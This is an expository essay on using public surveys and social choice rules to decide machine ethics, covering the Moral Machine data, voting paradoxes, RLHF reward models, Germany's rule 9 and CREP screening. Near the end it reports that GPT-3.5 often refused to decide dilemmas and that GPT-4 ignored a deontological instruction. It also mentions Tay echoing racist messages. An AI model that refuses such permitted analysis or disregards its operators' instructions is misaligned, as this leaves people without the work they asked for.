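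The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food more evenly than the algorithm did, with an inequality score of 32, so the algorithm's result in the first row isn't impressive by itself. Its advantage is that it also sent more food to poorer areas without making journeys longer.

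### From prototype to policy

Noothigattu and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept. So did Freedman and colleagues, who advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Lee and colleagues connected their tool to the charity's own software but measured its results only on past donations. They left the final decision to a human dispatcher, who sees the top twelve recommendations and how each group ranked them.

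The most similar system in use is the score that ranks patients waiting for a donated lung in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the policy, must assign a weight to each attribute in the score, such as medical urgency, expected survival and the ease of getting the organ to the patient. In an exercise that OPTN (2021) describes, participants compared two attributes at a time and marked how much more important one was. UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, also analysed thousands of past rankings of patients to estimate the weights implicit in the old policy.

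These answers didn't set the weights automatically. The lung committee compared the community's priorities with its own and with existing policy, then prepared to repeat the exercise itself, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2020). This resembles the weak form of premise 4 that Awad and colleagues accept, in which experts make the rule after finding out what other people prefer. Valapour and colleagues write that the network can adjust each weight as the transplant community's views change. The network has developed similar proposals for kidneys, livers and pancreases, which Weimer describes as a mixture of values and evidence.

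## What no method of adding up can deliver

Averaging everyone's preference vectors can leave a minority losing most disputes, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Social choice theorists have looked for a better rule since the eighteenth century, and they have proved that no rule can have all the properties we would naturally want.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose that a car's brakes fail and it has three paths:

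- Straight on, it kills a child who is crossing against the light.
- To the left, it kills two pensioners on the pavement.
- To the right, it hits a wall and kills its own three middle-aged passengers.

Dora wants as few deaths as possible, and Emil wants to spare the young. Farah thinks whoever did most to cause the danger should bear it, so she would sacrifice the passengers first, then the child who ignored the light, and the pensioners last.

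| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Straight on | Left | Right |
| Emil | Left | Right | Straight on |
| Farah | Right | Straight on | Left |

Dora and Farah would rather go straight on than left, Dora and Emil would rather go left than right, and Emil and Farah would rather go right than straight on. Every path loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

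If the software compares two paths and then compares the winner with the third, the path it leaves until last always wins, so an engineer who chooses the order is also choosing who dies, probably without noticing.

No single Moral Machine dilemma could produce a cycle, because each had only two outcomes. A model that gives every outcome a score can't produce one either, since scores always form a ranking. But whichever path scores highest, two of the three people would still prefer the same alternative.

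### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions. A finite group of people rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow required four things of the rule:

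1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The collective ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive. If it puts straight on above left, and left above right, it also puts straight on above right.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. The collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

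Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four. A dictator here is one person whose preference between any two options becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else prefers.

The example of Dora, Emil and Farah shows where the difficulty comes from. Condition 4 requires the rule to settle each pair of paths separately, and on each pair two of them agree and the third disagrees. A rule that treats all people and all paths alike must side with the two every time, side with the one every time, or call all three paths equal. The first two options produce a circular ranking, and the third gives the car no way to choose. Arrow's proof also covers rules that favour some people or some paths.

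Designers usually give up condition 4. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, breaks it. Suppose three people rank the paths straight on, left, right, and two rank them left, right, straight on. Left wins by seven points to six. Now suppose those two change their minds about the passengers and rank the paths left, straight on, right. Straight on wins by eight points to seven. Nobody has changed their view about whether to hit the child or the pensioners, but the car now hits the child.

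This is less absurd than it looks, because someone who places a third path between the other two may feel more strongly about the choice between them. The economist Eric Maskin proposed a weaker version of condition 4 that lets the rule also use the number of options each person places between the two being compared. The Borda count satisfies this version and, according to *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), is the only good rule that does when there are four or more options.

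But the number of options someone ranks between two others is a crude measure of how strongly they prefer one to the other, because it depends on which options are listed. Suppose there is no wall, and the software lists two left paths across the same pavement, a few centimetres apart. Three people rank straight on first, then left, then further left. Two rank left first, then further left, then straight on. Left again wins by seven points to six. If the software had listed only one left path, straight on would have won by three votes to two.

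Giving up condition 4 also leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree completely. This example with 23 people comes from Conitzer and colleagues, with paths in place of their letters:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Straight on, left, right |
| 4 | Straight on, right, left |
| 9 | Left, right, straight on |
| 4 | Right, straight on, left |
| 2 | Right, left, straight on |

Under the Borda count, right wins with 25 points, against 24 for left and 20 for straight on. Instant runoff first removes right, which has the fewest first places, and straight on then beats left by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs ignores the narrowest one and picks left. The choice between these three reasonable voting rules therefore determines whether the passengers, the child or the pensioners die. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the common rules agree when people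 differ only through random noise, but the differences among these 23 people are not only noise.

### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Perhaps a survey should ask for reasons as well as choices, as the kidney researchers recommend. But adding up reasons has its own problem, called the discursive dilemma.

A panel of three considers Nyholm and Smids's case of the truck, the car with five passengers and the man on the pavement. All three agree that the car should mount the pavement if and only if both five lives count for more than one and passengers are entitled to shift danger onto a bystander.

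| | Five lives count for more | Passengers may shift the danger | The car should mount the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts each reason and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give a complete and consistent set of collective judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual judgements, treats people alike, and settles every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

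The designer therefore has to choose between counting votes on the reasons, which would make the car mount the pavement, and counting votes on the conclusion, which would not. The Moral Machine recorded only conclusions. Someone who wants to build explicit moral reasoning into a car would more naturally count reasons, and could claim just as much public support for the opposite behaviour.

Elizabeth Anscombe, who had disputed Foot's verdict on the scarce drug, found a related paradox that can arise even when the questions have no logical link. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three issues. Suppose the issues are whether a car should slow down at blind crossings, leave cyclists extra room, and accept some risk to its passengers to protect pedestrians. Two people want all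 three measures, and the other three people each want a different one. Every measure passes by three votes to two. Yet three of the five people disagree with two of the three measures, and would vote for having none of them over having all three.

### When the survey's own statistic opposes the majority

The Moral Machine's main results are average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which measure how much a feature raises a group's average chance of being spared. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can favour a feature that most people oppose, even if everyone answers rationally. A positive AMCE for pedestrians therefore does not establish that most people want cars to favour pedestrians.

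Suppose a car can spare many or few people, who may be pedestrians or passengers. Three voters care most about numbers but favour pedestrians when numbers are equal, and they rank the groups in this order: many pedestrians, many passengers, few pedestrians, few passengers. Two voters put passengers first whatever the numbers, and their order is: many passengers, few passengers, many pedestrians, few pedestrians.

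If each group faces an opponent drawn at random from all four, and a match against the same group counts as half a win, a voter's first choice wins 3.5 contests out of 4, or 87.5%. The second choice wins 62.5%, the third 37.5% and the last 12.5%.

| Group | Spared by each of the three | Spared by each of the two | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many pedestrians | 87.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
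| Many passengers | 62.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Few pedestrians | 37.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Few passengers | 12.5% | 62.5% | 32.5% |

Pedestrians survive in (67.5% + 27.5%) / 2 = 47.5% of cases and passengers in 52.5%, so the AMCE for pedestrians is −0.05. But three of the five voters favour pedestrians, and pedestrians would win three of the four possible majority votes against passengers. The AMCE would still be negative, at −0.10, without the cases that set pedestrians against pedestrians or passengers against passengers.

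The two voters outweigh the three because they favor passengers more strongly than the three favor pedestrians. For the three, being a pedestrian raises a group's chances by 25 percentage points, while for the two it lowers them by 50.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that this is a reason to use the AMCE. In a study of an election, it gives the average change in a candidate's vote share when one feature changes, which depends on how much voters care as well as on which side they take. For example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal. Counting the voters with that preference would make handedness look very important, although hardly anyone would let it decide their vote. The AMCE would be close to zero, which is a much better guide to elections.

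Kosuke Imai (2020) concluded in *Discussion*, a commentary on the dispute, that both sides were right about the mathematics and disagreed only about which quantity is useful. The right choice depends on what the engineer wants to claim. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is a reasonable summary of how much a feature counts across many crashes, but it doesn't show what most people want.

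Large effects leave less room for a reversal. If every dilemma sets young against old, as on the Moral Machine, and everyone answered equally often, an AMCE of 0.49 means that at least 49% of people chose the younger group more often than not. For inaction, with an AMCE of 0.06, the minimum is only 6%.

### Who decides how to count

Some designers turn to the public because they think imposing their own ethics on everyone would be unfair, and others because they would rather not think about ethics at all. Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that neither is a strong reason to do so, because society has no single combined view to discover. Any combined view depends on three decisions that designers must make first.

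Standing is about whose views count. If a car learns from its occupants how fast to drive, the people who breathe its exhaust have no say. Baum cites a study in which an automated car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how it was programmed. Children also have no vote in elections, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

Measurement is about how to find out what those people think. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows what she says about how she should drive will save energy. Either could reflect her true view. Measured preferences can vary widely in practice. A review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present found annual discount rates from −6%, at which later benefits count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later benefits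 count for nothing.

The third decision is which rule to use for combining the views. Designers can't leave any of these decisions to the process itself, because somebody must first decide who votes on who gets to vote. Baum points out, for example, that women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik build on this argument and warn that aggregation hides moral decisions. They also question whether every matter belongs in a collective vote. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that people should have the final say over some personal matters. Ruth might claim this right over whether her own car may sacrifice her, whatever the survey found. But Sen also proved that no rule can always both guarantee such rights and follow every unanimous preference.

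Conitzer and colleagues defend social choice by arguing that AI developers already combine conflicting opinions and should therefore do so openly, with a rule that people can inspect and criticise. They propose having a jury rank a system's possible answers and combining the rankings by a stated voting rule before any training. They expect this to be fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. Social choice theory, which produced the paradoxes, also helps designers see which ones a given rule avoids.

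The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, and Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of voters, questions and rules as open problems. But publishing a rule doesn't justify it. If the 23 people above learn that the Borda count selected the passengers' deaths, they can reasonably ask why the designers didn't use instant runoff, and the designers can't answer that with another count of votes.

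### The voting rule inside a chatbot

Conitzer and colleagues' claim that developers already combine opinions is easiest to check in language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, to these choices.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

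In the second step, developers usually use the formula that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data. It makes the chance that someone picks a response depend on how far that response's score exceeds the alternative's. The formula therefore treats disagreement between people as random error around one shared set of scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people really disagree, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts, meaning how often people prefer each response to a random alternative (its win rate). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means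 a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win rates are in the same order.

Suppose the five voters from the pedestrian example compare four chatbot answers, each recommending that cars spare one of the four groups. The answers' win rates are the averages in the last column of that table. The reward model will score "many passengers" highest, at 72.5%, even though three of the five voters put "many pedestrians" first.

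Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of responses, because they regard the minority's choices as noise. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. "Many pedestrians" beats all three other responses, so it now comes first, which reverses the chatbot's advice about whom to save.

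Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a company trains a chatbot to help with college applications. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly helps most users but seriously harms those who need the grant. As a partial remedy, they have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of conflict. In their tests, this method detected the tension between raters who rewarded helpfulness and those who rewarded harmlessness.

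The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response, but real reward models calculate scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank a response below one that every rater liked less. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get that pair wrong. This breaks Arrow's condition 3, which all the standard voting rules satisfy.

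Near-duplicates, like the pavement that the software listed twice, are also common in chatbot training because models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others corrects for the duplication. But a developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average utility that a trained model provides with the best achievable average. In the worst case, the best average is at least about β times what standard training provides, where β is higher the more reliably people choose what they prefer. When training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, this factor can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare.

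An alternative called Nash learning reduces the factor to about β/2, and no method that uses only one anonymous comparison per person can do better in the worst case. It looks for a mixture of responses that does at least as well in pairwise votes as any other mixture, without using the scores. If one response beats every other by majority, the method always gives that response, so the five voters would get "many pedestrians". For Dora, Emil and Farah, it would choose each path a third of the time. A chatbot can easily vary its answers this way, but a car would be choosing at random who dies. Some people in the dilemma studies preferred a random choice, though many didn't.

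These are worst cases, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that standard training has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

### Escaping the theorems

Arrow's theorem and List and Pettit's theorem are proven, so a better algorithm cannot avoid their results while their conditions hold. But both theorems concern rules that must handle every possible pattern of disagreement, and Arrow's concerns only rules that use nothing but rankings. Real disagreements may be milder, and designers can ask people for more than rankings.

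Suppose people are choosing how much room a car should leave a cyclist, and each person likes a distance less the further it is from their favourite. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle. If five people favour 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2 metres, then 1.5 metres beats every alternative, because the three people who want at least 1.5 prefer it to anything shorter and the three who want at most 1.5 prefer it to anything longer. Many questions in risk-based planning have this form, so cycles are less of a problem there than in a choice between three sets of victims. Discussion may also lead people to see a question as a choice along a single scale. But cycles can return when people have to decide on two scales at once, such as the distance from the cyclist and the delay to traffic.

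Similar restrictions prevent the other paradoxes. The discursive dilemma can't occur if the panel can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters, as Baharav and colleagues note. So it can't occur in a set of questions on which nearly everyone agrees, as people do about ignoring gender.

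Better information also helps. If each person answers only one question, an even split could come from people who barely care or from two halves with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these populations, if preferences depend on the options' features in a sufficiently simple way. The time people take to answer may also help show how strongly they feel. Visitors to the Moral Machine made about 17 decisions each, so the raw data may contain more information about strength of feeling than the published averages.

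If Dora and Emil only slightly prefer left to right, and Farah strongly prefers right, a designer could break their cycle by choosing right. But this requires a common scale for how strongly different people feel, and a designer can't get one from the choices people make. Baum points out that some people also hold values they refuse to trade at all. One person may think that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. Both views would be infinitely strong on such a scale. The designer can cap their strength, but somebody has to choose the cap, and any cap misrepresents both people.

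## From what people answer to what a machine should do

If everyone accepted one rule for combining the answers, and under that rule cars should spare the young, then by premise 4 of the survey argument engineers would have a good reason to program cars that way. The first three premises concern what people want, what situations cars face and how to combine the answers. Premise 4 is a claim about what ought to happen, and survey answers alone can't establish it, however many there are.

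### The missing "ought"

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) accuse many AI designers of the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what is right solely from how things are. Their example is the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong. "Most people want cars to spare the young, so cars should spare the young" fails for the same reason.

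An extra premise, such as "machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe in people", would close the gap between what people answer and what a machine should do. Kim and colleagues reject this one because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned by watching pedestrians did better, but only because those pedestrians politely kept to the right. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle. A designer can prevent this by choosing whom the machine watches, but then the machine's ethics come from the designer.

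The makers of the Moral Machine made a similar choice when they left out race. Kim and colleagues think the results are therefore an incomplete picture of what people prefer, because they omit a widespread bias. They also think the results are not an ethical assessment, because nobody evaluated the preferences that remained. A defender can say that a survey should cover only the questions that the public may legitimately decide. But somebody has to choose those questions on moral grounds, and the same person could have excluded wealth or age too.

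Kim and colleagues argue that engineers can't defend following preferences by saying it produces the most good, because the "utilities" researchers estimate from clicks measure only what people choose, while utilitarians use the word for something valuable in itself, such as happiness. A visitor who saves the executive out of prejudice raises the executive's estimated utility without showing that anyone will be happier.

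In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team. First, they find out what the public would prefer. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that public agreement amounts to moral licence. Fourth, they treat that licence as permission to program cars that spare or condemn people outside them. Harris thinks every step fails. The argument depends most on the third, which looks weak even to someone who respects public opinion. People can accept a risk for themselves, but the pedestrian whom the car hits may have voted the other way or never have heard of the survey.

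Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) published a letter in *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) calls many of the preferences recorded in the experiment "actively repugnant".

The gap between "is" and "ought" is just as wide for ethicists' opinions as for the public's. Kim and colleagues discuss a system that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists, and they object that experts notoriously disagree. Nobody could check whether the experts' intuitions were reliable without already knowing which principles are valid. Whoever decides how a machine should act therefore needs an argument, and the gap is no reason to let experts decide instead of the public.

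Hubert Etienne, another philosopher, objects to the quality of the opinions. According to Rigley's (2022) summary of Etienne's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, he thinks that visitors to the website reacted at first sight without reasoning about what was right, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". A large sample doesn't correct this, because a shared prejudice pushes many answers in the same direction. Etienne also argues that people don't settle such dilemmas by voting, and that a car that decides by poll breaks the chain of responsibility, because the car is not a moral agent. In the abstract of a talk, he calls theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies.

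Informing people and giving them time to think might resolve his first complaint. It would not resolve the naturalistic fallacy, because well-informed opinions, however many are collected, still show only what people think and not what a machine should do.

### A rule that ignores age

In Germany, official ethics conflict with survey answers. In 2017 a commission that the transport minister had appointed published its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. According to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court led the commission, and its members included legal scholars, scientists and representatives of industry and the churches. That August, the government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules.

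Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents, and it has four parts:

- Cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who take part in creating a risk on the road may not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

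Awad and colleagues compared the commission's rules with the answers on their website:

| Choice | German commission | Visitors to the Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans (rule 7) | Humans |
| More people or fewer | No clear stance | More |
| Young or old | Car may not consider age | Young |
| Women or men | Car may not consider gender | Women, weakly |

The conflict over age is the serious one, because this was among the strongest preferences on the site. Does it count against rule 9?

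The idea behind the rule is that human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other. Germany's Constitutional Court applied this idea when it struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people in a building (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, *Human Realignment*, 2025). Someone could argue against the rule on moral grounds, for example that dignity doesn't rule out considering how much life each person has left, or that a pensioner has already had the years the child would lose. But the fact that millions of people chose to save the child is not by itself a moral argument against the rule.

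Awad and colleagues write that a government which gives children no special status must explain why and prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices some. They don't say that public preference makes a rule correct, though they come closer to it at one point. Respondents from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who cross illegally, and Awad and colleagues say this limits how far the last part of rule 9 generalises. That may be right about where the rule would be popular, but it doesn't show where the rule is correct.

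*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, written by members of the team for Behavioral Scientist, also uses rule 9 as an example of a tie that public preferences might break. It describes the second and third parts of the rule as contradictory, since a car can hardly reduce the number of injuries without trading some victims for others. But the two parts may be compatible, because a manufacturer can lower everyone's risk in advance, when nobody knows who the victims will be, and still refuse to pick out one identified person to die for two others.

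### Cars that people refuse to buy

The best argument for consulting the public holds even if the public is wrong. Awad and colleagues say that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But they argue that even a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens disliked it so much that they rejected self-driving cars. This argument doesn't commit the naturalistic fallacy, because it uses the survey only to predict what people will accept and relies on a separate moral premise, that safer roads are worth having.

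The argument could be powerful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, that self-driving cars would kill 100 if everybody used them, and that one of those 100 deaths involves a choice between a child and a pensioner. If an unpopular rule for that one case kept 5% of traffic in ordinary cars, about 45 more people would die each year. To prevent those deaths, someone who believed that cars should ignore age might reasonably accept a rule that takes age into account.

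The Moral Machine asked visitors what a car should do, not whether they would buy it, and the answers can differ sharply. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite the figures from that research. About 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives, but on a scale from 1 to 100, their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them was only 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them and their families.

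Sales depend on the second set of answers. If acceptance were all that mattered, manufacturers should build cars that put passengers first. Most participants judged the opposite to be right, and European rules now forbid such cars. Savulescu and colleagues think the state can use incentives or even coercion to get safe cars onto the road, but participants said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government made cars that would sacrifice their passengers compulsory.

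It is also unclear which rule about age would cause more anger. Awad and colleagues expect outrage when a car kills a child it could have spared, while De Freitas and Cikara found more outrage at cars that deliberately kill members of one group.

The acceptance argument also needs a limit. Suppose that buyers in some region would reject any car that treated ethnic groups equally. If enough of them did, their refusals would lead to more deaths than the discrimination would, and the argument would imply that cars should discriminate. Anyone who rejects this conclusion believes that some principles should hold even if fewer cars are sold and more people die. The German commission included equal treatment by age among those principles. A critic who wants to exclude it has to show that favouring the young is a more respectable preference than favouring one's own ethnic group, and sales forecasts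 are not evidence for that.

### When the principles are in dispute

Noothigattu and colleagues, who designed the voting system for cars, go further and propose to automate ethical decisions "even in the absence of such ground-truth principles" by aggregating people's opinions, as LaCroix (2022) points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. They use opinions to make the decision itself, not just to predict how the public will react to it, because there is no agreed theory to use instead.

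Readers easily confuse the two claims, partly because some of the same people made both. The article that says the public should not be the primary arbiter ends with the hope that a community can decide what is right and have machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". By contrast, the team members who wrote for Behavioral Scientist reject the idea that engineers should simply code the preferences into cars.

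The bolder claim doesn't have to be a fallacy, because it can rest on the principle that fairness requires giving everyone an equal say when people can't agree on what is right. Many people accept something like this about elections. Savulescu and colleagues add that the main moral theories conflict over these cases, and that the theories depend on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose backgrounds may be unusual and whose answers, too, shift with the wording of a question. Ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They also think that an intuition gains some support if it is common across cultures and nobody has traced it to a bias.

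An equal say in an election comes with safeguards that a website lacks, such as representatives who answer for the result and rights that a majority cannot easily remove. An article in The Conversation, published the day the Moral Machine results appeared, argues that a human driver who hit somebody could not justify it by showing that most people would have made the same choice. The article proposes dealing with moral disagreement through democratic participation, in which people have to justify their choices to one another.

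The claim also applies only where philosophers really disagree about principles. They disagree about whether age matters, but hardly any of them think that a car should favour executives or women, so even the bolder claim gives the survey no authority over those questions. The argument still lacks a way to tell which preferences should count.

### Screening what the public wants

Awad and colleagues suggest that their three strongest results (preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young) could serve as building blocks for machine ethics. Savulescu and colleagues object that the strength of a preference is the wrong test of whether machines should follow it. The results of that test vary by place, since respondents in Southern countries favoured people of high status almost as strongly as the young. And a preference for one's own ethnic group would deserve no weight even if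 it were strong.

Their alternative adapts reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person who uses it compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles. Suppose she believes in always saving the most lives but thinks it wrong to shove a man off a footbridge to save five. She must revise one or the other, and she keeps revising both until they fit.

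Collective reflective equilibrium in practice, or CREP, starts from the public's judgements about cases instead of one person's:

1. **Screen the answers.** Researchers check that the sample represents the population, that participants understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers don't depend on mood, order or wording. Where they can, they compare the answers with behaviour. Some experiments in virtual reality, for instance, suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than they say in questionnaires.
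2. **Test what remains against ethical theories.** A preference that several rival theories support is easier to justify to people who disagree about the theories. The deliberators discard one that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.
3. **Deliberate and write a policy.** Citizens' juries discuss the issue first, where this is feasible. Policymakers then work with ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public, and the result goes to the ordinary democratic process.

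CREP can revise or discard the public's preferences, but unlike Rawls's method, it doesn't revise the theories. This is because it aims to find an acceptable policy, not the true theory of ethics. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a preference that some theories support and others reject.

They try the procedure on several preferences, using three theories. Their Kantian theory forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit. Under utilitarianism, the right option is the one that produces the most well-being. In Rawls's version of contractualism, it is the one people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people in the crash they would be.

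| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Discard |
| Sparing more people | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Sparing the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports, if the gap is large | Deliberate further |

The condition "if the gap is large" comes from an experiment in which participants behind a veil of ignorance decided which of two infants to rescue. When one infant would live much longer than the other, they tended to save that one. When the difference was small, such as 41 years against 40, they tended to prefer a coin toss. Someone equally likely to be either infant can expect 20.5 years if the longer-lived infant is always saved, and 20.25 if a coin toss decides. So participants who preferred the coin toss gave up about three months of expected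 life for an equal chance of being rescued.

If a child has 70 years left and a pensioner has 10, the same calculation gives 35 years for always saving the child and 20 for tossing a coin, so giving them equal chances loses many more years than in the previous case. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might spare a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but leave the choice between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old to chance. Rule 9 forbids favouring the 10-year-old over the 80-year-old.

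### Who does the screening

Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's results at the first step. They note that no demographic group reversed any preference, that people who saw only pictures answered like those who also read descriptions, and that people already consider age when allocating organs. But this check was too lenient on age. Under their own test, answers should not change with irrelevant changes in wording, yet support for ignoring age varied greatly with the third option offered. The gender preference, which they discard at the second step, would hardly have passed the first, since most people want cars to ignore gender when they can choose that answer.

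The second step gives the screeners still more power, because they choose which theories to include, and that choice can change the result. Savulescu and colleagues mention egalitarians, who want everyone to face equal risk, but don't give them a separate column. With a fourth column for egalitarianism, the theories would split two against two on age. A German constitutional lawyer might not count columns at all, because in that tradition dignity overrides the other considerations.

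Here too, somebody must first decide whose views count and how to measure them, as Baum warns about social choice. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* describes how designers could rig such a process while appearing to defer to society, much as authoritarian governments do with sham elections. Screening people's preferences creates another opportunity for manipulation, because a screener can dismiss an inconvenient preference as a bias.

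Savulescu and colleagues reply that the final group acts on behalf of the public and has to work from the public's intuitions and principles, not its own. They also want people to audit the decisions that cars actually make. These safeguards against abuse don't remove the screeners' discretion. The procedure improves on a poll mainly because the screeners have to give reasons for discarding a preference, and others can challenge those reasons. For example, if the public wants to spare the young and the policy ignores age, the screeners have to explain why.

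### Language models as respondents

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to language models. They typically describe many crash scenarios in words, ask the model to choose in each one, and calculate the same effects that Awad and colleagues calculated for people. They then score the model by comparing its answers with human answers.

Engel and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024. Takemoto found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with human preferences to some extent. GPT-4 more strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups, people who obey the law and people of higher status. In a multilingual study, Jin and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human answers and GPT-4o mini came furthest from them. Work from 2026, including *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* and the audit by Ng and Kasneci, also scores models by how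 closely they match human answers.

The result for status shows why such scores need careful interpretation. A model that favours executives matches the choices that visitors to the Moral Machine made by clicking, but not the equal treatment that most of them chose on the sliders a few minutes later.

Engel and colleagues ran an experiment with courts in mind, giving three OpenAI models 41 short cases, including trolley problems and similar dilemmas that earlier researchers had put to people. They repeated each case 25 times with o3-mini, up to 100 times with GPT-4 and 100 times with GPT-3.5. The repetitions show how much one model's answers vary, so 100 runs aren't equivalent to asking 100 people. The models were generally much more utilitarian than human participants, meaning they more readily sacrificed some people to save a larger number.

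The team then tried to correct this by instruction. They told the models to decide on utilitarian grounds, on deontological grounds (which treat each life as having absolute protection), or by balancing the two:

- GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide.
- GPT-4 stayed utilitarian and essentially ignored the deontological instruction.
- o3-mini followed the deontological instruction but would not balance the two approaches.

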